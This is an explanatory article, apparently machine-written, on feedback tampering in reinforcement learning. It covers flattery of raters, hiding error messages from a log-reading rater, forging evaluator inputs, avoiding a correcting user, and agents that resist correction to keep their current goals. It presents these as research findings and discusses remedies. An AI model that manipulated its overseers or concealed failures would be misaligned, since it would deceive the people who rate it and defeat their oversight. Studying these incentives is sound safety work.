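# Planning with a model of the human overseer, and the incentive to manipulate feedback

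## How an agent comes to plan around the person who rates it

An AI system that learns from people's reactions can raise its score by doing its task better or by changing how those people react. Researchers call the second method feedback tampering. The system influences the people who judge it, or the channel that carries their judgements, so that the feedback stops reflecting the task its designers intended. These people, called overseers, may be paid raters, supervisors or ordinary users clicking on what they like. Feedback tampering is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that bring in a high numerical reward. It is most relevant to agents that plan, since an agent that predicts the results of its actions may also predict how its overseer will respond.

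### Where the overseer sits in the mathematics

The usual description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. A transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a reward function turns what happened into a number r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still makes a difference. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a good policy is one with a high expected return:

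G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the first term, and Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such an agent myopic.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes the computation of reward, which defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". The word "arbitrarily" matters because an assistant can shift its user's opinion in many ways, even though it cannot set that opinion to any value it likes.

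*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops the usual simplification that the reward an agent observes always matches the true one, which it calls the secure feedback assumption. In its model of a personal assistant, the state of the world includes the user, down to the user's mental state, so the assistant's actions can change the feedback the user gives later. For example, an assistant might get its user dependent on addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) likewise says that manipulation and reward tampering occur when feedback mechanisms that were supposedly outside the environment become part of it.

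The most direct form of feedback is a rating, where the user says how satisfied they are and the agent receives the number as reward. Clicks, likes and emoji reactions can also serve as reward, without the user having to fill in a form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that scoring actions directly delays learning while the agent waits for a person, which is one reason to use indirect methods that people can answer in their own time. In a common indirect method, a person compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as feedback in which a person improves on imperfect behaviour, for instance by pushing a robot into the right position.

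Unlike a rating of the day's results, approval is an overseer's judgement of how good an action is, including all its later consequences. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use approval because the overseer has already considered those consequences, so the agent can optimize one step at a time. The drawback is that they must assume the overseer knows the environment well enough to judge.

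### Planning with a model that contains people

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people use the term loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. To plan, an agent has to compare the outcomes of different actions. A model that predicts the next observation without taking the agent's own action as an input is a poor guide for this, because it averages over whatever behaviour was in its data.

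A planner is an agent that chooses actions by comparing the futures its world model predicts. In the basic loop Murphy describes, the planner searches over possible future trajectories, scores each one, takes the first action of the best one, observes what happens and plans again. The work of an exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so practical planners prune or sample. The loop doesn't distinguish people from objects. If the user's reactions affect the reward, a good model will include them.

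Models of how users react already exist. In *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human conversations to reply as a user would, froze it, and then trained agents by reinforcement learning in conversation with it. On τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while talking to a user, a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when off-the-shelf frontier models played the user. With the purpose-built simulators, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

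Some simulated users also have moods. A prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) tells the simulated user to let emotion and intent respond to the current turn, but to change beliefs and values slowly and only with good reason. An agent could exploit this kind of structure if it had a reason to. The basic reward in MIMESIS does not directly give it one, since it scores the agent on the task. Another method in the same paper comes closer to feedback based on approval, because it turns the simulated user's private reactions into coaching notes for the agent.

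### A rated assistant over three days

Suppose a user rates an assistant at the end of each day. A day of real help earns a 6. A day of flattery earns a 5, but it makes the user more generous, so help earns an 8 on every later day. More flattery still earns a 5 but doesn't make the user any more generous. Over three days, the assistant has eight possible plans.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total rating | Days of help |
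|---|---|---|---|---|
| help | help | help | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 3 |
| help | help | flatter | 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 | 2 |
| help | flatter | help | 6 + 5 + 8 = 19 | 2 |
| help | flatter | flatter | 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 | 1 |
| flatter | help | help | 5 + 8 + 8 = 21 | 2 |
| flatter | help | flatter | 5 + 8 + 5 = 18 | 1 |
| flatter | flatter | help | 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 | 1 |
| flatter | flatter | flatter | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 |

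An agent that helps throughout scores 18. If it flatters once and then helps, it scores 21, the highest possible score, but the user loses a day of help. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the service had improved.

A planner with a one-day horizon helps every day, because helping scores 6 that day and flattering scores 5. A planner with a two-day horizon flatters first, because flattering and then helping scores 13, while helping on both days scores 12. If the planner has no final day and discounts future scores by a factor γ per day, flattering once at the start gives a higher total than always helping whenever γ exceeds one third. By Murphy's rule of thumb, an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T expects to carry on for about T steps, so this threshold corresponds to about a day and a half.

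A short horizon solves the problem only if the payoff from influence arrives late, as it does here. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that people have to see behaviour before they can judge it, so the incentive to influence the judgement exists even within a single interaction. If a compliment just before the rating form raised that same day's score from 5 to 7, the one-day planner would flatter too.

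Which plan the assistant chooses depends on the quality of its world model. If the model leaves out the effect of flattery on later ratings, the assistant predicts 5 + 6 + 6 = 17 for the flattering plan, which is the best in the table, and 18 for constant help, so it helps. If the model gives that effect a probability q, the prediction for the flattering plan becomes 17 + 4q, which exceeds 18 once q passes one quarter. The assistant with the cruder model therefore serves its user better, because improving the model leads the assistant to choose flattery.

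The assistant can plan this way without any wish to deceive or any concept of flattery. Its model only has to predict that ratings of its help will be two points higher after one kind of action. This is a fact about the environment, like the fact that a robot's battery runs down while it searches for empty cans (the textbook's example).

### Capability, incentive and tampering

Whether a system tampers depends on both its capability to tamper and its incentives, as Uesato and colleagues put it, and a system can have one without the other. An assistant that can only return search results might gain from flattering its user but have no way to do so. The one-day planner may be very good at flattery but lose a point each time it tries. Observing no tampering doesn't show whether the system lacked the capability, the incentive, or both. If it lacked only the capability, the same incentive may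 produce tampering in a stronger system.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. They identify these goals using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what. Their definition describes the agent's situation, so a particular agent may still plan or predict too badly to benefit from it. They also don't assume that an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to benefit, remarking that "competence often precedes comprehension".

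A model may also exploit its evaluator less than it could. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examines language models on coding tasks where an imperfect evaluator stands in for the real goal. It scores separately how well a model's reasoning predicts what the evaluator will accept and whether that reasoning contains a workable exploit. Instruction tuning and training on human feedback appeared to improve the models' ability to predict the evaluator when the researchers probed for it, while safety behaviour partly limited actual exploitation. This shows that counting exploits can understate how well a model can predict its evaluator. The evaluator here is not a person, so the result applies to human overseers only by analogy.

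How much capability an agent needs to influence its ratings depends partly on the overseer's condition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a tired overseer may approve any rationale that reads fluently. If training then counts those approvals as success, it will favour confident summaries and oversimplified, easily skimmed plans, which weaken oversight further. An agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could also time and word its plans accordingly. This loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and does not measure it.

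### Planners and policies learned by trial and error

Many agents never compare predicted futures, but they can also learn to flatter. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward each action leads to, directly from experience. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state. In the three-day example, if the state records the day and the user's generosity, then with enough practice runs the estimates for the first day settle at 21 for flattery and 19 for help, so the agent flatters without having predicted anyone's reaction. The estimate for help is 19 because the best continuation after helping on the first day is to flatter on the second and help on the third.

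*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent to control a simulated robot claw, using human choices between pairs of video clips. The humans saw the scene from a single angle and rewarded what looked right. The agent, which started from random movements, learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

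*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another case, a chatbot whose developers optimized it for a prediction of users' "love" reactions. The chatbot began saying "bye" more often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and its most heavily optimized version ended conversations for no reason. Users tend to leave a "love" at the end of a chat, so the optimization favored endings. The score rose without the chatbot doing its task better, but this is weak evidence of influence over people, because the chatbot did not have to change anyone's mood to raise the score.

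The line between the two kinds of agent is less sharp than it looks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its training method. Their procedure offers the agent either-or goals and infers from its choices which outcome is the likelier. If the agent succeeds at least a fraction 1 − δ as often as the best possible agent, on goals of up to n sub-goals, the procedure recovers a transition probability P with an error of at most

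√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.37 at n = 5 and 0.11 at n = 51. For agents that optimize only the immediate outcome, they prove that the policy reveals nothing useful about the transitions. Agents therefore need better models to pursue longer goals, and longer horizons also made flattery worthwhile.

The theorem assumes a fully observed environment in which every state is reachable from every other. The second condition fails if a person changes their mind for good. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first condition and extends the result to agents that randomize, though the recovered model is somewhat worse. Neither result covers a policy that is competent at only one task. Even when an outsider can extract a model from a policy, the policy does not necessarily use that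 model to choose its actions.

Language models blur the distinction further. Zhu observes that a network trained to predict the next word of text about actions and their consequences can learn both how to act and what will follow. Murphy remarks that in a language model, the policy and the world model are the same model.

The difference still affects how to read the evidence. A planner with an accurate model can find a tampering plan that nobody has tried and carry it out on the first attempt, whereas a policy that learns by trial and error generally has to happen to tamper during training and be rewarded for it. Many of the experiments on this subject use learned policies. Uesato and colleagues, for instance, used Q-learning and policy gradients, both of which are model-free. Applying results from such experiments to planners requires a further argument.

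The evidence comes in four kinds. Formal analysis derives from stated assumptions whether an incentive to manipulate feedback exists. Only this method can cover agents more capable than any yet built, but its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions. Experiments with simulated feedback channels and simulated users can show that a given training method does lead an agent to learn to tamper with feedback. The experimenters know the true reward and can measure the damage, but they also wrote the rules for how the simulated user reacts. Experiments with language models test systems close to the ones people use, and the flattery appears in actual sentences, but another model often stands in for the person. Only studies of deployed systems and human participants can show real people's opinions changing, but it is hard to attribute those changes to the system because nobody can observe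 how the same person would have changed without it.

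## Formal analysis: when influencing the overseer raises reward

### An agent that can forge its own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an ideal planner that can rewrite the signals it receives. The planner is modeled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. No computer could run such an agent, but it is useful for studying what planning leads to when computing power is unlimited.

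Normally an observation goes straight from the environment to the agent. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" in between. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, and the box runs that program on the incoming observation before passing it on. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

The reward is a number between 0 and 1 inside the observation, so a reinforcement-learning agent can have the box show it a 1 every time. It only has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from doing its job. Using the box then brings in at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone brings in at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice at the latest when

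P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will switch by the time P passes two thirds, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by about 0.91. A higher expected reward from honest work delays the switch, but as long as that reward is below the maximum, the agent will switch once it is confident enough in the box.

Other kinds of agent also use the box, for different reasons. A goal-seeking agent that recognises its goal by what it observes has the box display those observations. An agent that aims to predict correctly uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is trivial to predict. The exception Ring and Orseau found is a knowledge-seeking agent, which has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself.

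Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box already guarantees full reward, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its program. An overseer with the power to correct the agent would therefore be a threat, although the paper does not include one. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", only some of which are proofs. According to a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

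The delusion box alters the feedback the agent receives without changing the overseer's opinion. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, raise a similar concern by considering what an agent could learn from its rewards. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfies them. No observation can refute this, because every satisfying event the agent has experienced came with a reward. An agent that concludes this has a reason to interfere with how its reward reaches it.

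### Causal influence diagrams

Both arguments depend on a route from the agent's choice to its reward that bypasses the task. Causal influence diagrams are a systematic way to find such routes. A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the utility it tries to maximize (here, its reward), and circles, called chance nodes, represent everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision, called an information link, means that the agent knows the node's value when it decides. The agent can base its choice only on these values.

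A small diagram can represent the rated assistant from the three-day example. To limit the diagram to one decision, suppose the assistant chooses between help and flattery on the first day and always helps on the second. A square represents the choice. One arrow runs from the square to a diamond for the first day's rating, and another runs from the square to a circle for the user's generosity. A third arrow runs from the circle to a diamond for the second day's rating.

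Under an older definition, an agent has an incentive to influence a variable whenever it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that this is too broad, because a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. They require that the agent's decision can affect the variable and that the effect makes a difference to utility. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive.

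The exact definition uses a hypothetical. Take an optimal policy and let U be the utility it earns. Now let the agent act as before, but give some variable X the value X_d that it would have had if the agent had chosen d instead. Everything downstream of X adjusts. The agent has an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative d and some possible state of knowledge k at the time of decision for which

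E[ U with X set to X_d | k ] ≠ E[ U | k ].

In the example, flattery is optimal because it earns 13 points over the two days, while help earns 12. If the assistant still flattered the user, but the user were as generous as they would have been after a day of help, the total would be 5 + 6 = 11. Since 11 differs from 13, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the user's generosity.

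The definition covers more than successful manipulation. Suppose flattery raised the second day's rating only from 6 to 6.5. Flattering first would then score 11.5 and helping first would score 12, so the best policy is to help, because flattery loses 1 point on the first day and gains only 0.5 on the second. But the incentive remains, because the assistant would score 6 + 6.5 = 12.5 if it could help first and still get the flattered user's more generous rating. An assistant can therefore have an incentive on a person's mood even when its best policy does not try to change that mood.

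The graphical test does not require these numbers. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision is compatible with such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and cares about test results. Attendance lies on a path from the decision to the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control it. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot influence illness. The lecturer also cannot influence the reviews of their latest paper, and those reviews do not affect the test results.

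Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, and the actual dependence can be zero. If flattery had no effect on the user's generosity, the same diagram would still be correct, but the incentive would be gone.

The strong assumptions in a diagram are its missing arrows. A designer who forgets that ratings depend on mood will draw a diagram with no path through mood and derive a worthless guarantee from it. The proof in both directions covers a single decision, but the half that rules out incentives extends to longer interactions, because an agent cannot earn reward through a variable that its actions don't affect.

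Information links allow a further distinction. If every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing that variable only by making it more informative about something else. For example, an assistant might ask which of two flights its user prefers. The question influences what the user says, but provided the question doesn't also affect the rating directly, the answer can raise the rating only through the ticket the assistant then books. Flattery, by contrast, can raise the rating without any later action by the assistant.

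### Changing the scoring rule

The implemented reward function, the rule that actually scores the agent, is typically a program running on a nearby computer, and designers may keep updating it from human feedback. Physically separating the agent from this program may not prevent the agent from tampering with it. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

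In this model, the reward function has a parameter that can change over time. At step t the agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the current parameter. The designers intended the reward to be R(Sₜ; Θ*), with a fixed parameter Θ*. An action can affect both the next state and the next parameter, so the diagram has two short paths from action to reward. The agent can earn reward by changing the world, as intended (A₁ → S₂ → R₂), or by changing the parameter used to score it (A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂).

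The worked example is a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designers want only diamonds. Each diamond in the goal area adds Θ_diamond to the reward, and each rock adds Θ_rock. Each parameter has its own square on the board, and stepping on that square flips the parameter's value between −1 and +1. The reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Another square holds the user, who corrects the reward function whenever the agent visits.

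The reward at each step then depends on what is in the goal area and on the state of the two parameters:

| In the goal area | Initial function | After the user's correction | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one diamond | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| one rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| one of each | 0 | 0 | +2 |

An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. Setting the parameters from the starting position takes one step on the diamond parameter's square, provided the agent also avoids the user. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 2. The intended reward function assigns this result 0, less than it would assign a single diamond alone.

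In this model, an agent can tamper with its reward function without touching any code, by staying away from the user who would have corrected it. The designers hoped the implemented function would end up matching the intended one, on the conditions that the agent did not walk around the user and did not step on the parameter squares. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as influencing it by making such a condition fail.

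They claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, and they note that it gains nothing by tampering if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. They also concede that nobody could identify tampering from the plain Markov decision process, where stepping on a parameter square is a move like any other. It counts as tampering only because the designers have declared that those squares are the reward function and that the agent ought not to avoid the user. The formal analysis assumes this judgement. Several remedies change which version of the parameter the agent optimizes, and the conditions under which they work need separate analysis.

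### Controlling what the evaluator sees

A correct reward function still gives the wrong reward if its input is false. Everitt and colleagues call falsifying that input tampering with the reward function's input, and they trace the delusion box to the same problem. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

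In the gridworld version, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four squares. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to that view, which stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The highest-reward plan is to fill all four squares with fake diamonds and then look at the goal area (a fifth fake would clear the whole view). The reward function calculates correctly throughout. The path in the diagram runs from the action to the relation between the world and the view, then to the view, and finally to the reward.

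If the agent and the reward function share a camera, this forgery also spoils the agent's own view, which it may need in order to act. With separate cameras, the agent keeps its view, so its net incentive to forge is stronger. Human evaluation is generally closer to the case with separate cameras. For example, a coding assistant can read every file and error message, while the person rating it reads a short log.

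Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in which people compare pairs of runs and the agent trains on a reward inferred from their choices. The standard model says that a person prefers run s to run s′ with probability

σ( β (G(s) − G(s′)) ),

where G is a run's true total reward, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β controls how reliably the person picks the better run. Lang and colleagues keep this formula but replace G with G_obs, the total a person would expect given what they saw and what they believe about the rest. If the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees, unlimited comparisons reveal G_obs up to a constant. Training then selects the policy whose runs look best.

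A rater can err in two directions. The overestimation error E⁺ of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, again with a floor of zero. Averaged over the runs that a policy π produces, with J for the true total and J_obs for the apparent one, these quantities satisfy

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Suppose training picks a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. Its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means raters overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

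Lang and colleagues call the two cases deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than the reference policy and it also looks better to them overall. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less and it is actually worse. Overjustification gives the rater a more accurate picture, but informing the rater can take too much time away from the task. They compare this to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour going over last week's work in detail, the advisor is very well informed, but there is no time left to plan what comes next.

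A small example shows how hiding errors can raise an agent's reward. An agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns 10 more. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the error message subtracts 1 more because the user dislikes it. The attempt succeeds half the time. The rater sees only a log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5), and so values the run at the average, −2.

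| What happened | True total | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

The agent averages (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 with open logs, and the rater's estimate matches. With hidden errors, it averages (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 but appears to average (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5. Training therefore favors the policy that hides errors. The rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average, which makes this deceptive inflation. Open logging would look better only if the rater suspected a hidden failure with a probability above five sixths.

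Making raters more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If the chance of success is 30%, the best policy is to stop after the driver, for a total of 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, and a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values that run at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Attempting the installation with open logs is worth 0.3 × 11 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.5, and the rater values it correctly. To show that it has nothing to hide, the agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification.

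Telling the training method what the rater can see and believes helps with both problems, but doesn't always fix them. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched on error-hiding, so no number of comparisons can determine the value of each outcome separately. Even a method that models the rater perfectly could still settle on a reward function that favours hiding. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small settings with a simulated rater, and it produced the truly best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the theory had allowed for failure there. In the fourth setting, the 50% case worked out above, the agent kept hiding errors.

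They model an idealized human rater who computes expected values over everything that might have happened, and they acknowledge that real people don't do this. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that tells its rater false things about its own work. The rater's preferences are fixed in the model, so the agent can only affect what the rater believes about a particular run.

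### Changing the person

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) study media recommendation to a person who does change. The state is typically a record of the user's recent clicks, the action is to recommend an article, and the reward comes from clicks or likes. If that were everything, the diagram would contain only the recommendation, the click record and the reward.

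A thought experiment shows that a recommender system's records can lack information that helps predict what a user will read. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a platform. The system has recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three, so their records are identical. Alice clicked because politics interests her, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the system next recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to read it, but nothing in their records explains the difference.

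The explanation has to be a hidden variable, the user's real interests and opinions, which the paper writes as θᵀ. It affects future clicks. Recommendations also affect it, since what people read can change what they care about. Adding these two arrows creates the path

recommendation → hidden preferences → later clicks → reward.

The designers intended the shorter path, from recommendation through clicks to reward. The longer path also runs through the user's preferences, which creates an instrumental control incentive on them. An agent may gain by first changing what the user likes and then supplying it.

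Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between user tampering that is "learnable" and user tampering that a recommendation algorithm "exploits." Tampering is learnable if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences at some time. The influence must increase expected reward, so a causal path from recommendations through preferences to reward is not enough. The algorithm exploits tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one the same learning process would have taught it to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

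The definition of exploitation is hard to check because it compares the actual policy with the one that would have been learned if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. In a simulation, a researcher could remove that effect and train again, but nobody can do that to the users of a real platform. Even in a simulation, two training runs can differ by chance, so a difference at a single state is weak evidence unless the learning process reliably finds the best policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a learning algorithm with that guarantee for their simulation, and it learned to polarize artificial users.

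They also argue that user tampering isn't tampering with the reward function. A click on a political article earns the same reward before and after the user's opinions shift. The shift changes how likely the user is to click, which is part of the environment's transition function, so they call this "transition tampering". In the gridworld, by contrast, a rock in the goal area earned −1 under the corrected reward function and +1 after the agent altered that function.

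Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" more broadly, to mean inappropriate influence on the whole reward process, including how data reaches the reward function and how users update it. They cite a hypothesis that social media algorithms sway users' emotions to generate more likes. If that is true, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, they count it as a present-day case of tampering with the reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this view somewhat intuitive, since the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns reward, but they think it misplaces the causal link.

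One could say that flattery changed the scoring rule in the user's head, or that it changed an environment which then produced a higher number. The ratings and the planner's best plan are the same under either description.

The label does matter for the remedies, and there is a good argument for the narrower usage. Several proposals against reward-function tampering assume that the hidden parameter carries no information about what the world will do next. That assumption fails in recommendation, because a user's preferences determine the next click. The gridworld also has an intended parameter that no action can alter, since the designers still want diamonds after the agent has flipped the squares. A recommender can change a reader's political opinions themselves, so it is much less clear which opinions an honest recommender should be faithful to.

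Better supervision doesn't remove the path either. A popular proposal is to give the overseer an AI helper that points out flaws in the agent's work. Ward and colleagues observe that the overseer's preferences still lie between the agent's behaviour and the feedback, so the incentive to influence those preferences can remain, and the agent may also have a reason to deceive the helper. The helper may well make manipulation harder, but this would reduce the agent's capability to manipulate and leave its incentive unchanged.

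### Whether a learner finds the strategy, and whether it is wrong

Incentive analysis can predict behaviour without any knowledge of an agent's inner workings, but Carey and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. The diamonds in the diagram must also be the rewards the agent actually optimizes, and the one-day planner does not optimize tomorrow's rating. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) generalizes this point using elasticity, meaning how much behaviour responds to an incentive. The elasticity is zero if the incentive never enters the agent's decision problem.

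Even when the decision problem includes the incentive, a trial-and-error learner still has to find the strategy during training, so Kasirzadeh and Evans treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for user tampering. How often real training methods discover the strategy is an empirical question that analyzing a diagram cannot settle.

The arrows also don't separate bad influence from good. A music service might play a listener unfamiliar jazz because people who acquire the taste listen for longer. If it would not have done so in a world where tastes never change, it meets the definition of exploiting user tampering, even though many listeners would welcome the influence. Ward and colleagues mention a narrower notion, manipulation, meaning influence that is both intentional and covert. Covert influence includes appeals to a person's biases and emotions. They say it is unclear whether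 current systems manipulate people in this sense. A reader replied under their post that almost anything could appeal to someone's biases, so what counts as covert will depend on subjective judgement or social norms. The objection is reasonable, because a recommender that trains on clicks has no record of which clicks came from an appeal to bias.

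## Formal analysis: objectives that fix which feedback counts

In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, flipping the two parameters increases the agent's reward because each step is scored by the reward function in force at that step. If later versions of the function didn't affect the score, the agent would gain nothing by altering them. Designers can arrange this by scoring every plan with the reward function in force when the agent makes the plan, treating feedback as evidence about a goal that no action can change, or using the feedback the overseer would have given if the agent had followed some harmless policy. None of these designs requires the agent to predict its overseer less accurately.

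### Scoring the future by today's reward function

A standard agent planning at step k maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over all later steps t. Under current-reward-function optimization, the agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. It still uses its world model to predict future states, but it scores them all with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described agents that could rewrite any of their own code, including their reward function.

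In the gridworld, the standard agent tampered and received a reward of 2 for one rock and one diamond. The initial function assigns 0 to that outcome and 1 to a rock alone, so an agent that maximizes the initial function no longer benefits from flipping the parameters.

The rated assistant changes its plan too. Before any flattery, the user would give a day of help a 6. By that standard, flattering once and then helping scores 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, while helping throughout scores 18, so the assistant helps throughout. Unlike the assistant with the crude world model, this one may know that the flattered user will give it an 8, but it isn't maximizing that rating, so a better world model no longer makes it choose flattery.

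Scoring has to use the standard the user held before the action. Using the standard of a user who has just received a compliment would restore the incentive to manipulate feedback.

An agent of this kind can undo its own work. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then spend several more pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent, and how the agent responds to it depends on whether it accounts for such changes in its objective when it plans.

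If it does, it foresees that meeting the user will lead it to collect diamonds later, and its current reward function scores each diamond at −1. It therefore avoids the user, stays off the parameter squares and gathers rocks. This illustrates Steve Omohundro's (2008) argument that agents have reason to preserve their present goals so that their future actions will serve those goals. Such an agent never tampers to get an easier reward function, but it also resists correction.

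Now suppose the agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions. Under that assumption, meeting the user changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the parameter squares. The user's square lies directly below the agent's starting point, on the way to the rocks. The agent walks over it, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. This outcome depends partly on where the user stands. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

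Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a family of techniques with related aims. One aim is to change smoothly from one reward function to another, with the agent acting as if it did not expect the change. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which values a state by the best action available there, may ignore later changes of objective by default. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take such changes into account. Designers might prefer this if they worry more about accidental changes to the reward function than about their own ability to revise it.

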